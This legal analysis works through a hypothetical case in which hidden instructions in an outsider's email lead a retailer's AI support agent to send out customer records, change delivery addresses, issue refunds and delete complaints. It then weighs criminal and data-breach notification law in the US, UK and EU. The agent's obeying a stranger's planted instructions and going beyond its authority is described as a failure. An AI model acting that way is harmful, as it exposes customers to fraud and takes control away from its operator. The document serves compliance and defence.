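California's computer crime law may be easier to apply. It defines access to include causing input to a computer or causing a computer to process data, and the offence that Amazon relied on covers a person who causes unauthorised access as well as one who gains it directly. This did not help Amazon, because the court thought that the shopper was also the person causing the access. It might well help the retailer, because the outsider's email started the chain of events.

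### Commands that cause damage

Prosecutors can charge the outsider over some of what the agent did without proving unauthorised access. A separate CFAA offence covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorisation. The person need not enter the computer, but the damage must be unauthorised. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

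In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a housebuilder sued a union that had organised a flood of calls and emails to its offices. The Sixth Circuit rejected the claim of unauthorised access because the company's phone and email systems were open to the public. It let the claim about damage go ahead because the same calls and emails had stopped the company from using those systems properly.

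The outsider's email was a transmission of information, and arguably of commands. The deleted complaints are no longer available and the 40 delivery addresses are wrong, so both fit the definition of damage. The exported records fit it poorly because copying leaves the originals intact. A prosecutor would more naturally use the federal wire fraud statute for the refunds, since it covers schemes to take money by deception over the internet and does not require access to a computer.

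Alston & Bird report that a June 2026 executive order told the Department of Justice to prioritise enforcing existing computer crime laws against AI-enabled intrusions. The order did not change the CFAA's wording, so the doubt about "access" remains.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

British law describes the outsider's conduct more directly. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that this access is unauthorised. They do not have to log in to the computer or otherwise enter it. Under section 17, securing access includes altering, erasing, copying or using data, or having it output from the computer. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access and does not have consent from someone who is.

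The Act applies if, for example, the outsider or the retailer's computers were in the UK. The outsider's email caused a computer to run the agent, which output the customer records, altered the addresses and erased the complaints. The retailer consented to none of this, and somebody who hides instructions from human readers probably knows that. The offence would be complete even if the export had failed, because the outsider need only make a computer perform some function, intending to secure access.

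A company's consent to receiving customer enquiries at a public support address would be unlikely to cover an email written to take other customers' data, though an outsider might argue that it does. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), about a teenager who had sent some five million emails to a former employer, the High Court accepted that the owner of an email system normally consents to incoming messages, but not to messages meant to disrupt the system rather than to communicate with its owner. Lennon faced a charge under section 3, which deals with impairing computers, so the case is only a guide to section 1.

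In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers had a computer operator look up cars on the Police National Computer for private reasons. The High Court found no offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, because the officers had authority to access the data, whatever their motive. The US Supreme Court reached much the same conclusion in *Van Buren v United States* (2021).

In 1999, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided whether the United States could extradite Allison. An American Express employee in Florida had given him and others customers' account details, which they used to forge cards and withdraw cash. She could open every customer's account on her computer, but her employer had authorised her to open only those assigned to her. The Lords held that authority must cover the actual data concerned, and authority over similar data is not enough. An employer's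 rule could therefore limit authorised access even without a technical barrier.

That makes it harder to decide in the UK than in the United States whether the agent itself had authority. If the retailer had authorised its agent to open only the record of the customer writing in, *Allison* suggests that the other records were outside the agent's authority, even though its account could reach them. The agent could not commit the offence, which requires a person, but the retailer could not accurately report that its agent had stayed within its authority.

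Lord Hobhouse's comments on *Bignell* in the *Allison* judgment also give the outsider their best argument under British law. He thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right, but for a different reason. On one view of the facts, the officers had only asked another person to use the computer, and the operator had acted within his authority by answering a request made in the proper form. The outsider could similarly argue that they only made a request, and that the support agent was authorised to answer it because answering requests is its purpose.

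The comparison fails because the officers made their requests to a human operator, who then used the computer. An AI agent is itself a program, so a person who sends it instructions directly causes a computer to perform a function. The officers were also entitled to make requests of the operator, whereas the outsider had no right to request other people's records. A British court would therefore probably find that the outsider had secured unauthorised access, whatever its view of the agent's own permissions.

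### The EU directive on attacks against information systems

Directive 2013/40/EU sets minimum standards for computer crime laws in most EU countries. Article 3 requires these countries to punish intentional access "without right" to all or part of an information system, at least in cases that are not minor. "Without right" includes access that the owner has not authorised, so the outsider easily meets this condition. But countries only have to make such access a crime when it is gained by "infringing a security measure", and it is debatable whether the outsider did this.

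The outsider did not defeat any password, because the agent logged in with its own credentials. A prosecutor could argue that the hidden text defeated other defences, such as a filter that scans emails for injected instructions or training that teaches the model to ignore them. That argument would be harder to make if the retailer had installed no such defences. National laws may go further than the directive, so the answer could also differ between countries.

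Article 5 has no such condition. It requires countries to punish anyone who intentionally and without right deletes, damages or alters data, again at least in cases that are not minor. As in the United States, the changed addresses and deleted complaints fit an offence more easily than the export of 1,800 customers' records, which is probably the worst of the four harms.

| What the agent did | US federal law | UK law | EU directive of 2013 |
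|---|---|---|---|
| Sent out 1,800 records | CFAA access offences, if emailing the agent counts as "access" | Section 1 | Illegal access, if the outsider infringed a security measure |
| Changed 40 addresses | CFAA damage offence | Sections 1 and 3 | Illegal data interference |
| Issued €60,000 in refunds | Wire fraud | Fraud Act 2006, which covers false statements made to machines | Not the directive's main subject; a 2019 directive covers computer fraud |
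| Deleted 300 complaints | CFAA damage offence | Sections 1 and 3 | Illegal data interference |

### Why a criminal answer does not settle the duty to notify

A prosecutor has to find the outsider and prove beyond reasonable doubt what they did and what they intended. A company deciding whether to notify only has to work out what happened to the data, who may hold it now and, under some laws, how likely anyone is to be harmed. It may have to decide within 72 hours, possibly before anyone knows who the outsider is.

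A crime can happen without a notifiable breach. If the hidden text had made the agent run a search but a filter had stopped the outgoing email, the outsider might still have committed an offence under section 1 of the British Act, though no customer's data would have left the retailer. The reverse also happens, as when the Bee Cheng Hiang leak exposed customers' data with no intruder to prosecute. No one had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, either. Alston & Bird think criminal intent would be difficult to prove where an agent's operator did not intend or anticipate such a break-in, but Hugging Face still had to find out whose data the agents had reached.

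*Van Buren* is the ruling a company is most likely to misuse here. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who is authorised to open his employer's business records for billing but obtains them to sell to a competitor, which does not violate the CFAA. If those records were about customers, however, a stranger would still have their data, and a breach law might well require the employer to notify them. The same would be true of the retailer's customers if a court acquitted the outsider because sending an email was not "access".

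A company also can't assume that a word has the same meaning in both kinds of law. The Ninth Circuit limited its holding in the Perplexity case to "access" as the CFAA uses the term. Breach laws have their own triggers, and European data protection regulators count disclosure to someone with no right to the data as a breach even if nobody broke in.

The retailer should therefore record in its incident file both that the agent used valid credentials and acted within its account's permissions, and that the outsider had no permission to see, receive or change any of the data. If the retailer writes only "no unauthorised access", whoever decides on notification will not have the second finding.

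## Testing for a personal data breach under the GDPR and similar laws

Under the GDPR, the more important of the two findings in the retailer's incident file is that the outsider had no permission for anything they obtained. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The UK GDPR has the same definition, so a British retailer would go through the same steps.

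### What happened to the data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The exported records and the delivery addresses qualify, and so do the complaints if they show who complained. The €60,000 itself is not personal data, but the entries recording whom the retailer refunded, and for which order, may be.

The EDPB sorts breaches by their effect on the data. Disclosure or access is a breach of confidentiality, alteration is a breach of integrity, and destruction or loss of access is a breach of availability. A single incident can involve all three, as the retailer's did when the agent disclosed records, altered addresses and destroyed complaints.

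Whether a disclosure was unauthorised depends on who received the data. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide for organisations that use agents, describes agents as a means by which an organisation carries out its own processing, so the agent is not a recipient. When the agent emailed the records, the retailer disclosed them to a stranger, even though nobody at the retailer intended it. FINRA may be right that prompt injection requires no unauthorised access by the agent, but the disclosure was still unauthorised.

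The requirement that the deletion be "accidental or unlawful" is easy to meet here. An act can be unlawful without being a crime. Under the GDPR, processing personal data is unlawful if it has no legal basis, and the retailer could hardly name one for deleting 300 complaints on a stranger's orders. The requirement mainly excludes acts that the controller lawfully intended. The controller is the party that decides why and how personal data is used, here the retailer. If the same agent used the same permission to delete old complaints every night under the retailer's retention policy, that would not be a breach.

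The remaining element is "breach of security", which Article 4(12) does not define. A company that would rather not report a manipulated agent is most likely to argue that this element is not met.

### An employee with valid access and a deceived call centre worker

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) works through 18 invented cases based on the notifications that regulators typically receive. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them would also judge the retailer's decision. None of the cases involves an AI agent, although two are similar to the retailer's.

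In Case 08, an employee who has handed in his notice copies clients' contact details from the company's database. His access is valid, and he needs the data for his work. Months later, after leaving, he uses the details to invite the clients to his new business. The EDPB treats this as a breach of confidentiality that the company must report to the regulator but not to the clients. The EDPB considers it a breach even though the company had nothing in place to stop him copying the data.

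The employee was authorised to use the data only for his job tasks. In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court held that exceeding that sort of limit is not a hacking offence, but the EDPB treats it as enough for a personal data breach. The retailer's incident can therefore still meet the GDPR's definition even though access was valid at every step.

The retailer's incident is clearer than Case 08 in one respect, because the agent sent the records directly to someone who had never been entitled to see them, whereas the employee in Case 08 once had been. But the employee meant to take the data, and an agent has no such intent of its own. Case 08 shows that misuse of authorised access can be a breach when the insider is the wrongdoer, but not whether it is one when the insider is deceived.

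In the EDPB's Case 17, a caller posing as a customer asks a telecommunications company to send the customer's bills to a new email address. The contact centre worker follows the company's identity check, which is to ask for the customer's tax number and postal address. The caller knows both, so the worker makes the change. The caller then receives the customer's billing information until the real customer asks the following month why the bills have stopped. The EDPB considers the risk high because billing data can reveal a person's habits and contacts and could help a stalker. The company has to notify both the regulator and the customer.

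The worker in Case 17 is a confused deputy. They acted honestly, used their own permissions and followed the company's procedure, but their actions benefited someone with no right to the data. Meta's support assistant did something very similar when it sent verification codes to email addresses attackers supplied.

The comparison with the retailer is good but not perfect. In Case 17, the caller impersonated a particular customer, so the fault lay in the identity check, which the EDPB says plainly was too weak. The retailer's outsider needed the agent to treat part of an email as an order, which did not require impersonating a customer. One of the EDPB's suggested remedies, a confirmation request sent to the customer's previous contact address, might have stopped the 40 address changes but not the export of 1,800 records. A company could also argue that Case 17 counts as a breach only because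 a security check failed, while no check failed in its own incident.

### Whether security failed if the agent worked as built

The wording of Article 4(12) gives that argument some support. The article covers an unauthorised disclosure only if a breach of security led to it. If every unauthorised disclosure were itself a breach of security, that condition would be redundant. The retailer could point out that its passwords were not compromised, that its systems admitted only an authorised account, and that the agent followed the text it was given, as language models do.

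The opening words of the definition do exclude some events. The EDPB's example is planned maintenance, which makes personal data temporarily unavailable but is not a breach of security. A company that deliberately sold its customer list with no legal basis would presumably fall outside the definition too, because it would have broken the GDPR while its security worked as intended. In both examples the controller chose the outcome. The retailer chose none of the four harms, and they followed a separate event, in which the agent began acting on instructions from someone with no authority to give any.

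Whether that event is a breach of *security* depends on the meaning of the word, which the GDPR uses broadly. Article 5 includes protection against "unauthorised or unlawful processing" in its security principle. Article 32 requires measures that keep systems confidential, intact, available and resilient. Its fourth paragraph also requires an organisation to ensure that people working under its authority process personal data only on its instructions. That paragraph mentions only natural persons, so it does not literally apply to software. But it treats control over who gives instructions as a matter of security, and an agent that obeys a stranger's email is a failure of that control. The EDPB adds in a footnote that a security incident can arise from internal processing that breaches security principles, as well as from an outside attack.

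The argument that nothing failed would also imply that SQL injection could never cause a breach, since the database does what its makers built it to do. Yet in Case 06 of the EDPB's examples, an attacker uses SQL injection to reach the hashed (scrambled) passwords of 1,200 users of a cooking website, and the EDPB has no doubt that the attack compromised confidentiality. Even if programmers can prevent SQL injection but not, so far, prompt injection, that difference affects how much blame the company deserves, not whether a breach occurred, because the data is in the wrong hands in both cases.

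The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has also treated whether a breach occurred as a separate question from whether the organisation holding the data was to blame. *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) arose from a cyberattack on Bulgaria's revenue agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that personal data from the agency's system was on the internet. More than six million people were affected, and several hundred sued. One of them asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, for her fear that someone might misuse her data. The Bulgarian court asked, among other things, whether the leak alone proved that the agency's protective measures were inadequate.

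The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it did not. Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, and "in no way purports to eliminate the risks of personal data breaches". A national court must examine the actual measures, how the organisation applied them and what they achieved, considering the risks, the state of the art and the cost. The organisation must prove that the measures were appropriate.

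An organisation can therefore suffer a personal data breach even if its measures were appropriate. Having appropriate measures is a defence to a claim under Article 32, but it does not mean that there was no breach under Article 4(12). The Court of Justice of the EU took the same approach in C-687/21 (2024), where employees had passed data to an unauthorised third party by mistake.

The judges in the Bulgarian case did not need to explain what "breach of security" means, because somebody had hacked in. A company could therefore still argue that its own incident involved no breach of security. That argument would be weak given the wording of Articles 5 and 32 and the EDPB's examples, and relying on it while the notification deadline runs would be risky. The EDPB notes that failing to notify and failing to secure data are separate infringements, and a regulator can sanction each separately.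 The fine for failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

The separation should also make reporting easier, since a company can tell the regulator about a breach without conceding that its security was inadequate. But the retailer might struggle to prove that its security was adequate. It gave a customer support agent permission to delete complaints and set no limit on how many records one email could contain. No employee approved the refunds. The AEPD's guide recommends controls on the tools an agent can use, filters on the data leaving it, human supervision of high-impact tools and a way to reverse the agent's actions. Any of these might have reduced the harm even if the injection had still succeeded.

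Australia and Canada have narrower definitions, and they treat this objection differently. Australia's Privacy Act 1988 covers unauthorised access to personal information, unauthorised disclosure of it, and loss where such access or disclosure is likely to follow. It doesn't separately require a breach of security, so an organisation can't escape the definition by arguing that no safeguard failed, but it must notify only if serious harm to someone is likely. Canada's federal private-sector privacy law covers loss, unauthorised access or unauthorised disclosure only if it results from a breach of the organisation's security safeguards or from a failure to establish them, and an organisation must report a real risk of significant harm. If a Canadian company argues that the outsider didn't defeat any safeguard, the regulator can ask whether it failed to establish one. The export of customer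 records would probably meet both countries' definitions, but the changed addresses alone would not, because neither definition mentions alteration.

### The Spanish and British regulators on AI agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guide divides threats to personal data into two groups: those from authorised processing, which the GDPR permits but which can still cause harm, and those from unauthorised processing. Processing is unauthorised when someone collects, accesses, uses or discloses data without a legal basis, valid consent or express authorisation. The AEPD puts prompt injection in the second group.

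Several of the attacks it describes resemble the retailer's incident. One is a "zero-click" attack, in which an agent obeys invisible instructions in an email without anyone clicking on anything. Another abuses a legitimate user's permissions to move from one connected service to the next. A third gets a file-management agent to delete data in bulk. The agent's access is genuine in all three cases, but the AEPD still treats the processing as unauthorised.

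In footnote 37, the AEPD explains that an attacker who is also a legitimate user has permission to use the agent but not to attack it, so the attack counts as unauthorised processing. This principle is useful for any company with a public chatbot or support address, since permission to talk to an agent does not cover everything a person can persuade it to do.

The AEPD does not apply this principle consistently. It places "model leakage" under *authorised* processing. Model leakage is the gradual escape of sensitive information through seemingly harmless questions and proper answers, until somebody can piece it together. In a later footnote, the AEPD describes it as a side effect of the system's normal operation. Yet in the same guide it also calls leakage an "attack" and explains how a person might carry it out by repeatedly rephrasing questions. By the reasoning of footnote 37, that person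 has permission to ask questions but not to extract other people's data, so this kind of leakage belongs in the same category as prompt injection.

The outsider could also have hidden no instructions and spent a month asking the retailer's agent small questions about one customer: whether her parcel had arrived, whether she preferred morning deliveries, whether the driver had left the last one with a neighbour. If the agent answered, it would have told a stranger when her home was likely to be empty. On the EDPB's reading of Article 4(12), this is disclosure to a recipient with no authority to receive it, though it is harder to identify when security failed. The AEPD's guide classes gradual leakage as a threat from authorised processing, but it sorts threats to help organisations plan for them and is not meant to assess particular incidents. It even lists personal data breaches among the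 possible results of an agent's faulty reasoning, which it puts in the same category. A company that relied on the classification might therefore wrongly decide that it had no breach to report. Separately, gradual leakage might never be noticed or reported.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, addresses agentic AI in *Data protection and privacy risks*. It says that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors, and that the organisation remains responsible for the processing. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but points out that they control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

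It also confirms that the security principle applies to any personal information an agent processes. It expects malicious third parties to try new forms of attack, such as distorting an agent's goals, manipulating its reasoning or poisoning its memory, and says that these put personal information at risk. It does not classify a successful attack as a personal data breach. Still, a British company would have trouble arguing that manipulation of its agent was unrelated to security when its regulator discusses such manipulation as a security threat.

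### When a company must report a breach

Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if a high risk is likely. Risk here means the risk of physical, material or non-material damage, such as identity theft, financial loss, discrimination or loss of control over one's data. Even if a breach meets neither threshold, the controller must record what happened, the effects and what it did in response.

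The word "unless" makes reporting to the regulator the default, so a company that is unsure needs a reason not to report. The EDPB says a controller should not wait for the results of a detailed forensic examination before assessing the risk. If the controller decides that a risk is unlikely and the harm then happens, the regulator can take action against it.

The EDPB's examples give a fair idea of where the thresholds lie.

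| Case | What happened | Must the regulator be told? | Must the people affected be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06 | SQL injection exposed 1,200 well-protected passwords from a cooking website | No | No |
| 13 | Two customers of a shoe retailer received each other's orders and packing bills | No | Not under Article 34, but the retailer needed their help |
| 08 | A departing employee copied clients' contact details | Yes | No |
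| 05 | Malicious code on a website exposed up to 213 job applications | Yes | Yes |
| 14 | A public office mistakenly emailed the details of over 60,000 jobseekers, with social security numbers, to the jobseekers themselves | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | A caller redirected one customer's bills | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | An attacker secretly forwarded a company's emails about payments, including pay data on 99 employees | Yes | Yes |

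The risk seems to depend more on what the recipient could do with the data, and might want to do, than on how many people are affected. A breach affecting one customer was high risk in Case 17, while one affecting 1,200 users did not amount to a reportable risk in Case 06. The packing bills in Case 13 showed a name, an address, an item and its price, which is much the same information as in the retailer's order histories, but someone who receives another customer's shoes by mistake is unlikely to be planning to misuse it. The data in Case 08 was equally ordinary, but the EDPB would not let the company treat the risk as low because the company had no assurance about what the former employee intended.

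Under Article 34, a company need not contact people individually if the data was unintelligible to whoever obtained it (because it was encrypted, for instance), if the company has since removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must make a public announcement instead. The retailer can't use any of these exceptions for the exported records, because the records were unencrypted, nobody can make the outsider delete them, and the retailer has its customers' email addresses.

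### The retailer's four harms

**(a) The export of 1,800 records.** This is a breach of confidentiality that the retailer must report to the regulator. It is harder to say whether the risk is high. Judged only by the data they contain, the records of the 900 customers in Spain fall between Case 08, which involved basic contact details, and Case 05, which involved job applications with much more about each person. But the order details raise the risk, because someone who knows what a customer ordered and when can write a very convincing email about a payment problem.

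The retailer also knows more about the recipient than the company in Case 08 did, because this outsider used the same email to obtain €60,000 by fraud. It should assume that the outsider will use the data for fraud as well, and tell the customers. This applies even if the outsider was only after money. In Case 18 the attacker was probably not looking for personal data, but the EDPB still found a high risk because the data could be used for fraud or phishing.

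The GDPR may also cover the American customers. If the retailer handles its customer data through an establishment in the EU, the GDPR protects everyone in the export, wherever they live. The 120 records with Social Security numbers would then be the clearest example of high risk, as in Case 14. If the retailer is based outside the EU and only sells to people there, the GDPR protects the Spanish customers, but the Americans have to rely on their own states' laws.

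**(b) The 40 changed delivery addresses.** Changing the addresses was a breach of integrity. If the retailer finds the changes before it ships anything, it can restore the old addresses and the risk may be slight. Once a parcel has gone out, the customer has lost goods, at least for a time, and a stranger can see from the packing bill who ordered what. Case 17 also began with a change to a single contact detail, and most of the harm came from what the company then sent there. The retailer may have to contact these customers even if the risk is slight, because some of them will have to confirm which address is right. The EDPB reached a similar conclusion about the mixed-up shoes.

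**(c) The 150 refunds.** The €60,000 loss falls on the retailer, and the GDPR does not cover it. There may still be a personal data breach, depending on how the agent issued the refunds. If it recorded them against other customers' genuine orders, those customers' records are now false, which would be an unlawful alteration of personal data. One of them might ask for a refund next month and be told they have already had it, or even be suspected of fraud. If the outsider had placed the orders under invented names, no real customer's data would have changed.

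**(d) The 300 deleted complaints.** If there is no backup, this is a permanent loss of availability. A customer whose complaint has disappeared may miss out on a repair or a refund, or lose the evidence that they complained in time, so the retailer should report the breach. If the retailer has a good backup, it may not need to report it. In Case 01 of the EDPB's examples, an attack encrypted a manufacturer's data, but the manufacturer restored everything within hours, and the EDPB found only minor consequences for the people concerned. The retailer must still record the deletion even if it gets every complaint back, because the EDPB counts a temporary loss of availability as a breach.

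The retailer should also consider these harms together, because the person who has the customer records also redirected the parcels. A risk that looks slight for one harm can be serious when the same outsider is responsible for all of them.

Customers may also sue. According to *Cybercrime* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the Bulgarian ruling, the fear that others may misuse one's data can itself be damage, and a person can claim compensation for it if the organisation infringed the GDPR. An attack by a third party does not excuse the organisation unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

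### The proposal to raise the reporting threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, partly to reduce the number of breaches companies report. According to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*, a controller would have to notify the regulator only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk, which is already the test for notifying individuals. The deadline would be 96 hours instead of 72. There would also be a list of situations in which a high risk is likely. The EDPB would prepare a common template for notifications, according to LexBlog (2025).

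The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks can begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position. The governments want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. They also rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU-wide portal for incident reports. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes their alternative, a national entry point in each country. Neither account mentions what the governments decided about the high-risk threshold or the 96-hour deadline. For now, the retailer has to work with the lower threshold and the shorter deadline.

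If the Commission's version became law, the retailer would still have to report the export, assuming that the risk is high. Companies would no longer have to report a breach like Case 08 to the regulator, or many smaller incidents with manipulated agents, such as one in which an agent gives a stranger a few customers' contact details. These would still be personal data breaches, and companies would still have to record them. But the company that deployed the agent would decide whether the risk was high, and the regulator would see the record only if it had another reason to ask for it.

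## Applying US laws on breaches of personal information

Under the GDPR, the retailer has to report the export to its regulator and should tell its 900 customers in Spain. The outsider has the same kind of record for 900 Americans, but most US breach laws protect only certain kinds of information, so the retailer has to check what each American's record contains to know whom it must tell.

The United States has no general federal law that makes companies tell people about a breach. All 50 states have their own notification laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, as do the District of Columbia and several territories. Which law applies depends on where the customer lives. Federal rules add duties for companies in health care and finance.

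### Whose authority matters under state law

California passed the first of these laws in 2002, as Data Protection Report notes. The current text, which CounselStack reproduces, defines a breach as "unauthorized acquisition of computerized data" that harms the security, confidentiality or integrity of someone's personal information. A business must notify Californians if it reasonably believes that "an unauthorized person" acquired their unencrypted information.

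That wording avoids most of the trouble that criminal courts have had with "access". The duty depends on who acquired the information, so it doesn't matter that the retailer's agent had a valid account. The outsider had no right to the records and now has them in an inbox. The retailer doesn't need to decide whether emailing an agent amounts to entering a computer.

A company could still argue that California's term, "breach of the security of the system", requires somebody to have defeated its security. This argument is weaker than it is under the GDPR, because California defines the term only by an unauthorised acquisition and its effect on the information, and does not separately require a safeguard to have failed.

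In its June 2025 analysis of SB 446, the bill that introduced the 30-day deadline, the California Assembly's privacy committee also called an incident without an intruder a "data breach". The health insurer Blue Shield of California had deliberately shared website usage data with Google for advertising. For three years it had also mistakenly shared sensitive health information, affecting 4.7 million members. The committee's remark was background to a bill about deadlines and does not bind a court.

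New York's law originally covered only acquisition. Amendments that took effect in October 2019 added access, which made New York the fifth state to do so, according to ZwillGen (2019). The statute now covers access or acquisition "without valid authorization", and the duty to notify concerns information that "a person without valid authorization" accessed or acquired. In the retailer's case that person is the outsider, even though the agent's credentials were valid.

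The two states' laws could give different answers if no data left the retailer. Suppose the hidden text had told the agent to find customers with a Social Security number on file and redirect only their parcels. The agent would have searched the numbers for the outsider but not sent them anywhere. California's duty would not arise, because the outsider would not have acquired any of the numbers.

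The retailer would have a harder decision in New York. It could argue that the outsider never saw a number, and that the agent, which processed them, had permission. However, the New York State Senate's text includes use as well as viewing in its list of signs of unauthorised access, and the outsider used the numbers to choose victims. The second argument seems better, because the list would make little sense if a person had to see information to access it. But this reading is untested, and it stretches "access" to cover a person who only gave instructions.

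Some states also set a threshold of harm. Ohio Revised Code's *Private disclosure of security breach of computerized personal information data* covers only incidents that involve both access and acquisition and that cause, or seem likely to cause, "a material risk of identity theft or other fraud" to a resident. If any of the exported Social Security numbers had belonged to Ohio residents, the retailer would have had to tell them, because the recipient had already used the agent to steal €60,000.

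Ohio's threshold matters more when an agent malfunctions than when an outsider manipulates it. If the retailer's agent had mistakenly sent the same records to another customer, who reported it and deleted the file, the retailer could reasonably decide that Ohio required no notice. An outsider who tricks an agent into sending Social Security numbers probably plans to use them, so a company will rarely be able to call the risk immaterial.

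### The exception for an "employee or agent"

California's definition of a breach has an exception that could mislead a company with an AI agent. No breach occurs if "an employee or agent" acquires personal information in good faith and for the business's own purposes. New York and Ohio have similar exceptions. A company might argue that its AI agent counts as an "agent" and acquired the records in good faith while answering email, so no breach occurred.

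The exception suits someone like a payroll clerk who opens the wrong employee's file. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act on another's behalf and under their control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as agents. Federal rules on health data also use "agent" in this legal sense. Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), the federal common law of agency determines who is an agent.

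California, New York and Ohio do not define "agent" in their breach laws, so a court could conceivably count software as an agent. A California law that Alston & Bird describe weighs against that reading. It generally stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The law does not concern breach notices, but it reflects the view that an AI system is something a company uses and remains responsible for.

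Even if software could be an "agent", the exception would not cover the export. It protects the agent's own acquisition of the records, but not the outsider's. Emailing the records to the outsider was also an unauthorised disclosure. California withdraws the exception if the information is "used or subject to further unauthorized disclosure", and New York and Ohio also withdraw it after an unauthorised disclosure.

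The exception could matter if a filter had stopped the outgoing email. In California and Ohio the retailer would not need it, because no outsider would have acquired anything. In New York someone might argue that the agent's retrieval of 1,800 records was access without valid authorisation, especially if the retailer had told it to open only the record of the customer writing in. To use the exception, the retailer would have to show that the agent acted "for the purposes of the business" even though it was carrying out the outsider's purposes. It would also have to explain what good faith means for a program. An employee fooled by a convincing email honestly believes they are doing their job, but it is far from clear that a court could find the same about a language model. The retailer would do better to show from its logs that the outsider never received or used the data.

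New York has a separate exemption for "inadvertent disclosure by persons authorized to access private information". To use it, a business must reasonably determine that the exposure is unlikely to lead to misuse or financial harm. It must keep a written record of that determination for five years. If the incident affects more than 500 New Yorkers, it must also send the record to the attorney general within ten days.

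This exemption fits better than the good-faith exception because it at least deals with disclosure. The disclosure was inadvertent on the retailer's part, although the outsider intended it. The retailer could also argue that it was the authorised "person" and the agent was its instrument. But it could not reasonably determine that misuse was unlikely when the recipient had just committed fraud. The exemption might help a company whose agent sent a file to a known, cooperative recipient by ordinary mistake.

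### Which of the 900 Americans the retailer must tell

California and New York protect a person's identifying information only in combination with a listed item, except for online login details, which they protect on their own. Both lists include Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers, medical information and certain financial account details. California's also includes genetic data and records from automated licence plate readers.

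A name, email address, delivery address and order history would not normally be enough to create a legal duty to notify, and none of the exported records contained a password. The retailer's duty therefore depends on the 120 Social Security numbers.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the export | 600 | 300 |
| Customers who must receive notice | 80 | 40 |
| Customers whom the state law does not require the retailer to tell | 520 | 260 |
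| Must the retailer tell the attorney general? | No | Yes |

The retailer must tell New York's attorney general about 40 people, but it does not have to tell California's attorney general about the 80 people it must notify there. In New York, a business that notifies even one resident must also inform the attorney general, the department of state and the state police. In California, a business must inform the attorney general only if it has to notify more than 500 residents, according to the California Attorney General's *Search Data Security Breaches*. The outsider obtained records on 600 Californians, but only the 80 who must receive notice count towards that threshold.

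The other 780 Americans face the same risk of convincing fraudulent emails as the Spanish customers. State lawmakers designed these lists mainly around identity theft, so the lists leave out much of the information that makes such an email convincing. The retailer can choose to tell all 900, and may have to if the GDPR covers its American customers.

The contents of the order histories could change these numbers. Both states define medical information to include a person's medical history and their physical or mental condition, as well as treatment or diagnosis "by a health care professional". This wouldn't matter if the retailer sold shoes, but if it sold glucose monitors and incontinence products, an order history might disclose a customer's physical condition. A purchase is weak evidence of a condition, since people also buy things for relatives, and the retailer could argue that the words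 "by a health care professional" limit the whole definition. But if all 600 Californians had such orders and a court read the definition broadly, the retailer would have to notify all of them and the attorney general.

Encryption would probably not have helped the retailer either. Both states exempt encrypted information if the key is safe, which helps a company that loses an encrypted laptop. But an encrypted database still decrypts its records for an authorised account, so a manipulated agent receives readable text and sends it to the outsider.

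California's and New York's breach laws barely apply to the other three harms. The refunds cost the retailer money, and the deleted complaints gave the outsider no information. The 40 changed addresses are a slightly less clear case in New York, where altering private information can be a sign of unauthorised access. An address alone is not private information there, but identifying information combined with a Social Security number is. If one of the altered records also held a Social Security number, a customer might argue that the outsider had accessed private information by changing the record.

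The retailer must also offer the 80 Californians at least a year of free identity theft protection, because it was the source of the breach and Social Security numbers were involved. The penalty for failing to notify customers in New York would be small by European standards. If a court found that the retailer had knowingly or recklessly failed to notify the 40 New Yorkers, the civil penalty would be $5,000, because the statute applies the larger of $5,000 and $20 per missed notice, which here comes to only $800. The court could also award those customers compensation for their losses.

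### Use for an unauthorised purpose in Massachusetts

The wording of Massachusetts law fits a manipulated agent unusually well. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Definitions* describes a breach of security as unauthorised acquisition or use that creates a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud. The Legislature's *Duty to report known security breach or unauthorized use of personal information* separately requires notice when a business knows or has reason to know that a resident's personal information was "used for an unauthorized purpose".

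This second trigger depends on why the information was used, whether or not the user had permission to open the record. An improper purpose can therefore require notification in Massachusetts, even though the Supreme Court declined in *Van Buren* to treat one as a hacking offence. If the retailer's agent had used Social Security numbers to choose whose parcels to redirect, without sending any of the numbers out, the retailer would still have had to notify any Massachusetts customers whose numbers it used.

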